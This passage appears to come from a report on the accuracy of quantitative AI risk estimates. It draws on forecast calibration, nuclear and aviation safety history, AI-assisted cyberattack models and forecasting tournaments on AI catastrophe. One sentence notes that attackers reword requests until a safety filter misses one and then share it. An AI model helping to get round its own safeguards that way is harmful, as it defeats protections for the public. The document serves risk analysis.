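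Forecasts that are calibrated on average can still give the wrong cost for this rule, because overestimates for some patients cancel out underestimates for others. Threshold calibration requires the forecasts to be calibrated separately for the patients the hospital would make a booking for and for those it wouldn't, whatever cutoff it uses. Sahoo and colleagues prove that the predicted average cost of every such rule is correct if and only if the forecasts meet this condition. Their method finds the cutoff with the largest error, splits the patients into two groups there, corrects the forecasts in each group, and repeats until the largest error is small.

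They tested it on 26,089 stays in intensive care, using simulated hospitals with different cutoffs and costs. The table shows the average cost of the decisions and the average gap between predicted and actual cost, on a scale where one wrongful booking and one missed booking together cost 10. The simple forecasts are bell curves, and the flexible ones can take more complicated shapes.

| Correction | Gap, simple forecasts | Cost, simple forecasts | Gap, flexible forecasts | Cost, flexible forecasts |
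|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.189 | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Average calibration | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.165 |
| Threshold calibration | 0.017 | 0.170 | 0.015 | 0.166 |
| Distribution calibration | 0.033 | 0.173 | 0.077 | 0.188 |

Threshold calibration gave the most accurate predictions of cost, which helps a hospital judge whether a rule is worth adopting, but the decisions were no better than with average calibration. Distribution calibration is the strictest standard because it requires every distinct forecast to be right, but trying to achieve it made the flexible forecasts worse. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that too few patients had similar forecasts for the corrections to be reliable.

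The second test predicted local wealth from 4,191 satellite images from six African countries, with aid going to places below a cutoff. Threshold calibration again gave the smallest gap between predicted and actual losses without making the decisions worse.

Threshold calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts, since a forecaster who gave every patient the same hospital-wide forecast would also meet the standard.

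### Decisions without a record of outcomes

All these tests assume that people follow the forecasts and choose the best action, so they measure how useful a forecast could be. To show that a forecast improves decisions in practice, researchers would have to study real doctors or growers.

Withholding every AI model corresponds to treating everyone, and releasing every model to treating no one. By analogy with the medical results, if the average risk of a developer's models is above the limit, a developer whose risk estimates are too low could do worse than one that never releases anything. If the average risk is below the limit, a developer whose estimates are too high could do worse than one that releases everything. A hospital can look up its disease rate to see which error to worry about, but nobody knows the average risk of catastrophe from a new AI model.

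Correcting the estimates also requires data on outcomes. A rule of thumb in medicine is to check calibration on at least 200 patients who had the disease and 200 who didn't. If each release carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, a developer would need about 200,000 releases, 200 of them catastrophic, to meet this standard.

The decision can hide or change the outcome. If a developer withholds a model because of a high risk estimate, it never finds out whether the model would have caused a catastrophe. If it adds safeguards instead and nothing happens, the original estimate may still have been right. Sahoo and colleagues assume that forecasts don't affect outcomes, and warn that their predictions of loss may be wrong when forecasts do.

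Developers could use these methods for more common harms. For example, staff could review a sample of requests to identify attempts at fraud, then calculate the net benefit of a filter at different thresholds. But good calibration for fraud would be weak evidence of good calibration for biological attacks. The testicular cancer model was well calibrated in Norway but badly calibrated in Indiana, even though the disease and the operation were the same.

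## The record of nuclear and aviation safety

In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers also had to estimate the risk of a disaster with no record of outcomes. About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had released significant radioactivity. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated nuclear power, had polled experts in 1957 about the chance of a severe accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC put it at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

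### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC commissioned a calculation to replace the guess. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The NRC published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

The team looked for ways in which a reactor's fuel could melt, because only melting could release a large amount of radioactivity. It used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. With data on how often the parts fail, engineers can estimate how often a system will fail even if it never has.

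For example, the team expected a reactor to lose its outside power supply about once every five years. It estimated a 1.5 in 10,000 chance that the backup cooling system would then fail, and a 20% chance that the outage would last more than an hour. Multiplying 0.2, 0.00015 and 0.2 gives a probability of about six in a million per year that all three would happen. The backup system is almost four times as likely to fail when outside power is lost, partly because some of its pumps then depend on a diesel generator shared by two reactors. Ignoring this connection would have made the estimate almost four times too low.

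Adding up all such sequences gave one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). With 100 reactors, the chance of a core melt would be one in 200 each year. Most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people soon afterwards was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many. The team thought its accident probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five.

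Rasmussen's team argued that an error of a factor of ten or more would often not matter. This was reasonable for the team's main comparison, in which fires, plane crashes and other non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. Even if the reactor estimate had been 100 times too low, the other events would still have been 100 times more likely. But the estimated rate of core melts was one in 20,000 reactor-years, only half the limit of one in 10,000 that the NRC later adopted as a goal, so an underestimate by a factor of three would put the true rate above that limit.

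The comparison also counted only deaths within about a year of an accident, a problem that better probabilities would not have solved. The worst accident in the study would cause 3,300 such deaths, but also about 1,500 cancer deaths a year for some 30 years, so the comparison left out more than 90% of that accident's deaths.

An NRC history says that some AEC officials wanted to use the calculations to prove that reactors were safe. It also says that the study's summary presented the low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified.

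### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC set up an outside review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The seven reviewers included critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They could not tell whether the estimate of core melts was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow.

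They blamed scarce data, the difficulty of accounting for single events that disable several systems, and poor statistics. The team had estimated the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency by taking the geometric mean of two figures, one a million times the other. The result was 1,000 times lower than the higher figure, and Lewis and colleagues thought the lower figure was irrelevant.

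Other errors made the estimates too high. The study did not account for workers' ability to improvise, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The reviewers could not judge whether the errors that made the estimates too high outweighed those that made them too low.

The study's defenders had pointed to 50 cases in which predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within a factor of four. Lewis and colleagues replied that these were simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure depends on a single part with a known failure rate. The agreement was therefore little evidence of how accurate the estimates for a whole reactor were. In a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*), Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

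Some experts thought the review too harsh. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. The company was not neutral, since it had helped with the original calculations, but it still thought the error bounds were too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article that compares the study with operating experience, cites a milder conclusion from the electricity industry's research institute, that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily by much.

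In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and told its staff how they could use the rest.

| Use of the study | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Stating the overall risk of a reactor accident | The NRC does not regard the figure as reliable |
| Comparing reactors with other dangers | Only with a warning about the wide uncertainty |
| Comparing designs or accident sequences | Allowed if they are similar enough and staff consider the review's criticisms |
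| Estimating how often one safety system fails | Only with enough data, and with either a stated uncertainty or a cautious analysis |
| Serving as the main basis for a regulatory decision | Not allowed |

In the same statement, the NRC supported wider use of risk calculations in regulation. It no longer trusted the estimate of total risk, but it was willing to rely on comparisons between similar designs, where both estimates would share many errors.

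### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure and then failed to close, letting cooling water escape. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The commission concluded that equipment failures started the accident but poorly trained staff turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one.

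The stuck valve had the same effect as a small hole in the cooling system. The NRC study had estimated that, in plants of this general type, holes between half an inch and two inches wide would cause a core melt about once in 50,000 reactor-years, and holes wider than six inches about once in 330,000. By these estimates, small leaks were the larger danger, because they were more common and the emergency systems were not much more reliable at dealing with them. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's findings on small leaks and human error.

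The accident is only weak evidence that the study's priorities were right, though it is often taken as proof. Even if small and large breaks were equally likely to melt a core, the first to do so would be a small one half the time. The accident also differed from the study's main small-leak sequences, in which the emergency cooling failed. At Three Mile Island it worked until the operators reduced it. But the NRC could have improved training for small leaks without knowing whether the chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000.

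The accident at Three Mile Island released much less radiation than many people had feared. Pigford, a member of the commission, argued in *Supplemental View*, his addition to its report, that earlier studies, including WASH-1400, had suggested far more damage to the core and larger releases. He wrote this before anyone had looked inside the reactor. Inspections in the 1980s showed that about half the core had melted, although the containment building had held. An estimate of how often cores melt can therefore be too low while an estimate of the harm from each melt is too high.

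### Goals and small changes

The NRC later adopted a goal of no more than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. It treats this goal as a guide to judgment, and a plant whose estimate slightly exceeds it does not automatically have to close.

An estimate far below the goal may still be unreliable. In NUREG-1150, a later study of five plants, the NRC warned readers to treat core damage rates below one in 100,000 with caution, because the calculations might have missed some kinds of accident. Since 1975, engineers had discovered that the seals on a reactor's main coolant pumps could fail, and had found more ways for one problem to disable several systems. They had also found new ways to recover from an accident before the core melted, so not all the omissions made the old estimates too low.

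Much of the NRC's everyday work concerns changes to existing plants. An operator might want to test a pump less often, or keep the plant running longer while a backup is under repair. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998, sets limits on how much such a change may increase risk.

| Increase in core damage per reactor-year | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than one in a million | The NRC will consider the change, and needs no estimate of the plant's total risk unless there are signs that it is well above one in 10,000 |
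| Between one in a million and one in 100,000 | The NRC will consider the change if the total is below one in 10,000 |
| More than one in 100,000 | The NRC will not normally consider the change |

These are limits on marginal risk, with a check on absolute risk when the increase is larger. The guide also tells operators to track the combined effect of their changes, so that many small increases do not add up unnoticed. Similar limits, ten times lower, apply to accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate.

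Limits on an increase in risk still require roughly correct estimates. If an operator's estimates are all three times too low, a change that appears to add five in 10 million really adds 15 in 10 million and belongs in the second row. This mistake is less serious than it would be with a single cutoff, because its only effect is that the operator skips a required check of the total risk.

Under the guide, the risk estimate is only one test of a change. The change must also leave the plant with several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the operator must monitor the results. The NRC calls this combination of probabilities and engineering judgment "risk-informed" regulation. This approach protects against some errors in the estimate, since a second cooling system makes a plant safer even if an analyst has overestimated how reliable the first one is.

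The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the industry, argues that the calculations rest on false assumptions. One is that plants always follow the safety rules, although operators report more than 1,000 violations a year. Another is that plants have no design faults, although hundreds come to light each year. The calculations also leave out damage from aging and greatly understate how often workers make mistakes. If the group is right, too many plants appear to meet the goal. The ranking of plants could be wrong too, because aging and bad management affect some more than others.

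### Predicted and actual core melts

US commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. If the true rate of core melts had been the study's best guess of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one by then would have been only 2.5%. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would have been 39%, so the accident was strong evidence that the rate in the 1970s was higher than the study's best guess.

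The later record is less damaging to the study's estimate. The table compares the study's rate with the three best-known core melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). The last column gives the 95% range for the true rate if accidents happen independently at a constant rate.

| Reactors | Reactor-years so far | Accidents expected at one in 20,000 | Actual accidents | Plausible rates |
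|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | One in 900 to one in 200,000 |
| World | About 20,000 | 1 | 3 | One in 2,300 to one in 32,000 |

The study's estimate is inside both ranges, but so are estimates several times higher. Counting each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima would raise the world total to five. A broader count could also include partial meltdowns in early experimental and gas-cooled reactors.

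The study covered only American water-cooled reactors, so the world figures aren't a fair test of it. Chernobyl had a very different design, without the strong containment building of an American plant. The American figures are a fairer test, but with only one accident we can't tell a good estimate from one that is ten times too low. The accident rate has probably also changed, because operators improved training and equipment after each accident.

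Fukushima shows more about what such studies leave out. Its damaged reactors were of the same general type as one of the two that Rasmussen's team had analyzed in the NRC study. The team had dismissed the risk from large waves as negligible because a coastal plant must be designed for the highest water that can be expected. In 2011 a tsunami came over the sea wall and knocked out the backup power for three operating reactors. The calculation for waves depended on someone's judgment of the highest possible wave, and one mistake in that judgment affected every reactor on the site.

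Confirming that US plants meet today's goal would take about 30,000 reactor-years without serious core damage, or more than 300 years with the current number of US reactors. Confirming a rate of one in 100,000 per reactor-year would take about 700 years, even using all the world's reactors.

### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Aviation's limit is stricter, at one failure per billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that it covers any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that aircraft meet this limit would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

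Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. Suppose an aircraft can fly safely with either of two control systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is ten times better than the standard. But if 1% of the failures in one system also disable the other, both will fail once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times worse than the standard. To meet the standard, an engineer has to know almost exactly how independent the two systems are.

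Lewis and colleagues give two examples of accidents that damaged aircraft hydraulics. When a baggage door failed on a DC-10, the cabin floor buckled and damaged the hydraulic lines that ran along it. A 747 that hit the runway lights at San Francisco also lost hydraulic systems, but it landed safely because the designers had put another system out of reach of the damage.

Regulators therefore add rules that don't depend on the calculation. For example, no single failure may be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Software failures are especially hard to estimate because they come from design mistakes rather than wear, so there is no failure rate to look up. Developers of the most critical software must follow a stricter process of writing, checking and testing, but they do not have to show that it will fail only once in a billion hours.

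Wrong assumptions about people can also invalidate the analysis. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a fault in the aircraft's automatic flight-control software. In both crashes, the pilots faced several alarms at once and could not regain control. A certified aircraft has therefore passed a demanding analysis, but nobody has observed that it meets the one-in-a-billion standard.

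### The UK's two limits

British nuclear regulation sets two limits, a factor of 100 apart, on the risk of death to a member of the public. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the risk is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

This arrangement tolerates large errors in the middle of the range. If a plant's estimated risk is one in 100,000, the true risk could be up to ten times higher or lower and still fall within the middle band. The operator has to look for worthwhile improvements in either case, and many cheap ones will be worth making anywhere in the band.

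Errors near the two limits have different consequences. If a plant's estimated risk is five in 10 million and the true figure is three times as high, the operator may miss some improvements it should have made. If the estimate is five in 100,000 and the true figure is again three times as high, the plant is running at a risk the regulator considers unacceptable. The second plant therefore needs a more accurate estimate, or a larger safety margin, than the first.

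### Whether AI can follow the same path

SaferAI, the organization behind the cyber risk models described earlier, presents the Reactor Safety Study as an example for AI. It argues that the first numbers were poor, but that writing them down exposed the assumptions to criticism and drew attention to small leaks. Regulators could later set numerical limits, and decades of criticism improved the estimates.

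The history supports this only in part. The numbers were published, but Lewis and colleagues found the calculations so hard to follow that outside review had suffered. The NRC did not act sufficiently on the finding about small leaks, so the finding did not prevent Three Mile Island. Regulatory Guide 1.174 came 23 years after the study.

Critics of the analogy object that a reactor has known parts with measurable failure rates, while the misuse of AI involves people who adapt as incentives change. If AI makes a type of cyberattack more profitable, more criminals will attempt it, and their victims will spend more on defense. Multiplying estimates for each step can miss both effects. Some critics would therefore ask experts directly how much harm they expect from a model, so that the experts can allow for such reactions.

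SaferAI answers that specialists find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad one may be imagining different scenarios. A single estimate of the total risk also doesn't show which step of an attack contributes most to it, which a developer needs to know when choosing safeguards. These are good reasons to break the problem into steps when ranking safeguards, but weaker reasons to trust the total. Even perfect answers about each step would give the wrong total if the model left out how attackers respond.

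Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of the NRC study's calculations because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it. Lewis and colleagues called the omission proper. The study still described the probability of successful sabotage as "low", without calculating it. It also argued that sabotage should not cause worse harm than the worst accident. An equivalent limit is harder to find for AI, because the worst harm from a stolen or misused model depends on what someone chooses to do with it.

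AI also changes faster than reactors did. The NRC study took three years, and its team advised against applying the results to more than 100 reactors or more than about five years ahead. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so a three-year study would describe models that few people still used.

The comparison with nuclear and aviation safety is closer for safeguards that developers can test repeatedly. A developer can measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request, much as engineers measured how often a valve stuck. But a filter that misses one request in 1,000 during tests may miss a much larger share in use, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through and then share that version with others.

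## How accurate AI risk estimates are so far

Researchers have produced many AI risk estimates but can compare very few with actual harm, so most checks are indirect. A team can test whether its inputs fit known data, whether two groups of estimators agree, or how well the estimators forecast events that have since happened.

### Nine models of a cyberattack

SaferAI's report on its cyber risk models, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, shows how much judgment goes into a single estimate of damage. Its nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to state espionage, and each has its own type of attacker, target and method. The scenarios don't cover every kind of cyberattack, so adding up their risk estimates would not give the total risk from an AI model.

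The team divided each attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and kept the steps whose failure would end the attack. In one scenario, gangs of about ten people break into small companies through a flaw in a web application, copy their data, encrypt it and demand a ransom. The team's best guess is that, without AI, a gang gets in 60% of the time. If it does, it has a 50% chance of running its own code, then a 70% chance of gaining administrator privileges and a 65% chance of spreading to other machines. Once five easier steps are included, the whole attack has a 6.4% chance of working. At that rate, ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year and cause about $800,000 of damage per success would cause $102 million a year in total.

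The team checked this figure against data on ransoms. The ten gangs would collect about $21 million a year. If everyone in the business earned as much as these gangs' members, worldwide ransom payments would be about $600 million, which is fairly close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, and the ransom data can't be used to check the rest, which is the cost of recovery. Even the ransom data are rough, since one survey's average payment is about four times another's.

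The team estimated the effect of AI using two tests of hacking skill. Cybench has 40 puzzles from the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. The team assigned one test to each input that AI might change, although some of the matches were poor. For example, it assigned Cybench to ransom size because some of the puzzles involve cryptography, but conceded that skill at these puzzles may have little to do with how much victims pay.

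Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists invited estimated the inputs for the small-company scenario. The elicitation covered ten inputs at five levels of AI skill, in two rounds. It took about eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible numbers.

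A simulation combined the inputs, taking all the answers in each draw from a single specialist so that a pessimist's high numbers stayed together.

### The damage estimates

The language model also made estimates for the small-company scenario. The table shows the worldwide yearly damage that the simulation produced from its answers.

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
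|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high estimate for late-2025 models is about 200 times the low one. A regulator who wanted to keep damage from such attacks below $500 million a year could not tell from this range whether damage was already above that limit. The comparison between the two rows is more reliable because they share many errors. With the better model, the low figure is about three times as high, and the other two are a little less than twice as high.

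The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long tail of high values, so it isn't directly comparable to the $102 million without AI, which is a product of best guesses. Multiplying the best guesses for late-2025 AI gives about $260 million, or 2.5 times the figure without AI.

The human specialists' estimates of the damage AI would add were much higher than the language model's. Their distribution was also more lopsided, with a mean higher than three quarters of the simulated values. The specialists were less certain about more capable AI, as one would expect when nobody has seen such a system in use. The language model's uncertainty showed no such pattern. If the specialists are right, the table understates both the damage and the uncertainty.

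In the espionage scenario and in ransomware attacks on large companies, the language model's answers oddly implied that attackers with late-2025 AI would do less damage than attackers without it. This was partly because the model predicted that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But it also gave narrower ranges than those it was given for attacks without AI, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For a lognormal distribution, narrowing the range from a factor of ten either way to a factor of three cuts the mean by more than half.

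Both the language model and the human specialists made logical errors. The model's damage estimates were sometimes lower for AI that could solve a harder task, even though, according to its instructions, such AI could also solve all the easier tasks. One specialist's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of their estimate for attackers without it, and another specialist gave the same estimate at every level of AI skill.

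The team also tested whether the specialists knew how uncertain they should be. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. The correlation between a specialist's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across specialists. A high correlation doesn't show that a specialist is accurate, because the whole group could be wrong.

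*Scalable Delphi* (2026) provides a better test of language models as estimators. Panels of language models predicted how AI systems would score on tests whose results were known, and their predictions correlated with the results at 0.87 to 0.95. This is good evidence that such panels can put test results in roughly the right order. It is weaker evidence of calibration, because adding the same error to every prediction would not change the correlation. A panel that can predict test scores may also be bad at predicting how many criminals will use the AI.

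### Where attacks fail

SaferAI used the human specialists' answers to work out at which steps attacks on small companies fail most often. Without AI, gaining administrator privileges was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines. With late-2025 AI, the order reversed, because AI helped a lot with gaining privileges and little with spreading. Breaking in was the second-largest obstacle with or without late-2025 AI, but it became less important with AI that could solve every task in the two tests.

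A company could use this ranking to decide which defenses to strengthen as AI improves, but the order of two steps with similar estimates depends on small differences. Without AI, the best guess for the chance of success is 70% for gaining privileges and 65% for spreading, which would make spreading the bigger obstacle. Gaining privileges ranks as the bigger obstacle only because its range extends down to 25%, which pulls its average down to about 62%. An error of a few percentage points would reverse the order.

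### What the cyber models leave out

The models make each step depend on the one before, but they treat the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage as independent of one another. They also assume that defenses stay fixed while attackers adopt AI, and that every attacker has full access to AI with no working safeguards. The estimates are therefore too high if companies improve their security or AI developers block misuse. The models also leave out new kinds of attack, which makes the estimates too low, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

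SaferAI plans to compare the models' predictions with real incidents but has not yet done so. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses hardly change, reviewers can see that something is wrong with the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

### Asking for the total

The critics who would rather ask specialists directly for the total damage worry that a chain of steps can miss more than the reactions of attackers and victims. For example, governments might intervene once losses became severe, or software makers might use the same AI to find and fix their flaws before criminals did. Missing one such effect could matter more than misjudging any single step.

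SaferAI has found in its workshops that specialists agree more easily on narrow questions. The critics consider this a poor reason to prefer such questions. They argue that if specialists agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organizers' choice of model hides that disagreement. SaferAI replies that the totals may differ only because people had different attacks in mind.

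SaferAI also cites a standard textbook on expert elicitation, which refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which people gave better estimates when they estimated the parts. SaferAI acknowledges that these studies are old and may not apply to AI. A direct test would be to ask the same specialists for both the parts and the total, and see which better predicted the damage in later years. SaferAI would like to collect both and use the totals to correct its models, but has so far lacked the time and money.

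Breaking a risk into many steps may also bias the total estimate. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes a survey in which superforecasters, people with exceptional records on short-term questions, assessed each step of an argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A follow-up question was about the concern that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives totals that are too low, because people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened when estimating a later one.

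Suppose an argument has six steps and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance, for a product of 1.6%. If the first step being true makes the others much more likely, the right figure for each of the other five might be 80%, and the product would be 16%. The forecaster's total would then be ten times too low, although no single answer looks unreasonable.

### A network for phishing

Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence between events. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing it with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect which others. In its example, AI-assisted phishing, the nodes include how convincing the messages are, who the attacker is, how often filters catch the messages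 and how quickly defenders adapt.

An invented example shows what the arrows add. Suppose attackers are equally likely to have good AI tools or poor ones. With good tools, 40% of their emails pass the filter and 30% of those fool the recipient, so 12% succeed. With poor tools, both figures are 10%, so 1% succeed. The average success rate is 6.5%. An analyst who ignored the fact that both chances depend on the tools would multiply the average chance of passing the filter (25%) by the average chance of fooling the recipient (20%) and get only 5%.

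Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If an email has succeeded, there is a 92% chance the attacker had good tools. They can use the same calculation to update their estimates as incidents occur, or change one node at a time to see which most affects the final risk.

The drawback is that someone has to supply many probabilities. In the phishing example, the node for the increase in attack volume has four possible states. If it depended on three other nodes with three states each, it would need 81 separate probabilities. Few of these would be based on data, so specialists would have to guess most of them. Jackson and colleagues offer the network as a method, with illustrative nodes, and don't claim to have measured the risk from phishing.

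### Forecasting catastrophes

In forecasting studies, participants usually estimate the total directly. The best known study is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI and other risks. Participants made forecasts alone, argued in teams and then revised their answers. The table shows the final medians for AI.

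| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument did little to bring the groups' estimates closer together. The organizers could not score these answers, so they also asked participants to predict other people's forecasts. There is some evidence that people who do this well are more accurate on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether they are also more accurate on questions about 2100.

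The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people from the two extremes tried to find the source of such disagreements. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the skeptical group's 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, but the answer to one of the best questions was likely to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Their median estimates for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%, so much of their disagreement was about how soon the harm would come.

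The institute's study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, had a nearer forecast date, 2028. It surveyed 22 generalist forecasters as well as the 46 specialists whose median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5%.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a survey about a program that spreads between computers and destroys data. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite attack code, respondents' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple. Their median estimate of expected damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. They disagreed about which safeguards would help most. According to the study, the sample was small and the evidence behind the answers was fragmentary.

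Even a forecast for a single year can be hard to judge afterward. Suppose the respondents had put the chance of such a worm at 5% without the new capability and 15% with it. A year without a worm would be 95% likely under the first figure and 85% likely under the second, so it would do little to show which figure was more accurate.

Saeri and colleagues estimate a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years. This estimate will also be hard to check, because even if it is right, there is an almost four-in-five chance that no catastrophe will happen. The estimate assumes no new safeguards specific to AI, so if people add any before 2030, the outcome will be a poor test of it.

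### Forecasts with known outcomes

On questions about AI progress that now have answers, forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports a similar error. Most participants expected that AI would not match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but a model had already done so in 2025.

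The virology test was one of the conditions under which specialists raised their estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic to 1.5%. Anyone who relied on their forecast of when the capability would arrive would have used too low an estimate for 2025, even if the specialists were right about how it would affect the risk.

Forecasters may have overestimated how much AI helps people in practice. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial to test whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, which suggests that the models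 had helped less than the forecasters expected.

The participants also said they would expect the risk of an outbreak to double if a later trial found that AI made people five times as successful in the laboratory. Seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts brought their estimates of biological risk much closer together. This made the group's answer more precise, but not necessarily more accurate.

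Errors in opposite directions can cancel out and make an estimate look better than it is. Suppose the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3% without a new AI capability. A panel thinks there is a 20% chance that the capability will arrive and that it would multiply the risk by five. The true chance is 80%, and the capability would only double the risk. The panel's estimate and the correct one are both 0.54%. But once the capability arrives, the panel will raise its estimate to 1.5%, when the true risk is 0.6%.

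These results don't show which forecasters to trust about catastrophes. Predicting a test score or a laboratory trial requires knowledge of AI and biology, but predicting an attack also requires knowledge of who wants to carry one out and what would stop them. No resolved question has tested whether forecasters have that additional knowledge.

### Why small probabilities are hard to check

If a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year, independent of other years, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below *p* requires enough years without a catastrophe for this chance to fall to 5%.

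| Yearly risk to rule out | Years without an event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Showing that a yearly risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 years without an event. One event during those years would raise the time needed to about 4,700 years.

Choosing between two estimates takes almost as long as confirming one. The biological risk study's two medians, 0.3% and 1.5%, differ by a factor of five. Someone who thought them equally likely to be the true yearly risk would need about 250 years without an epidemic to become 95% sure of the lower one. One epidemic would multiply the odds favoring the higher estimate by five, and undoing that would take more than 130 years without another.

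Airlines can collect evidence faster because thousands of aircraft fly at once. Running 1,000 copies of an AI model for a year provides less evidence than 1,000 years of independent experience would, because the copies share the same weaknesses and face the same attackers. A method that defeats the safeguards on one copy will usually defeat them on all. The risk also changes with each new model, so years without incidents on older models are weak evidence about the latest one.

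### Incidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but didn't, such as an attacker getting AI help with a dangerous pathogen and failing at a later step. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so analysts can learn their rate sooner. If investigators find 20 in a year, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 2%. With 20 observed, the true rate of near misses is probably between 12 and 31 a year if they happen independently. But the one in 1,000 chance is a judgment, and if it is ten times too low, the final risk estimate is too.

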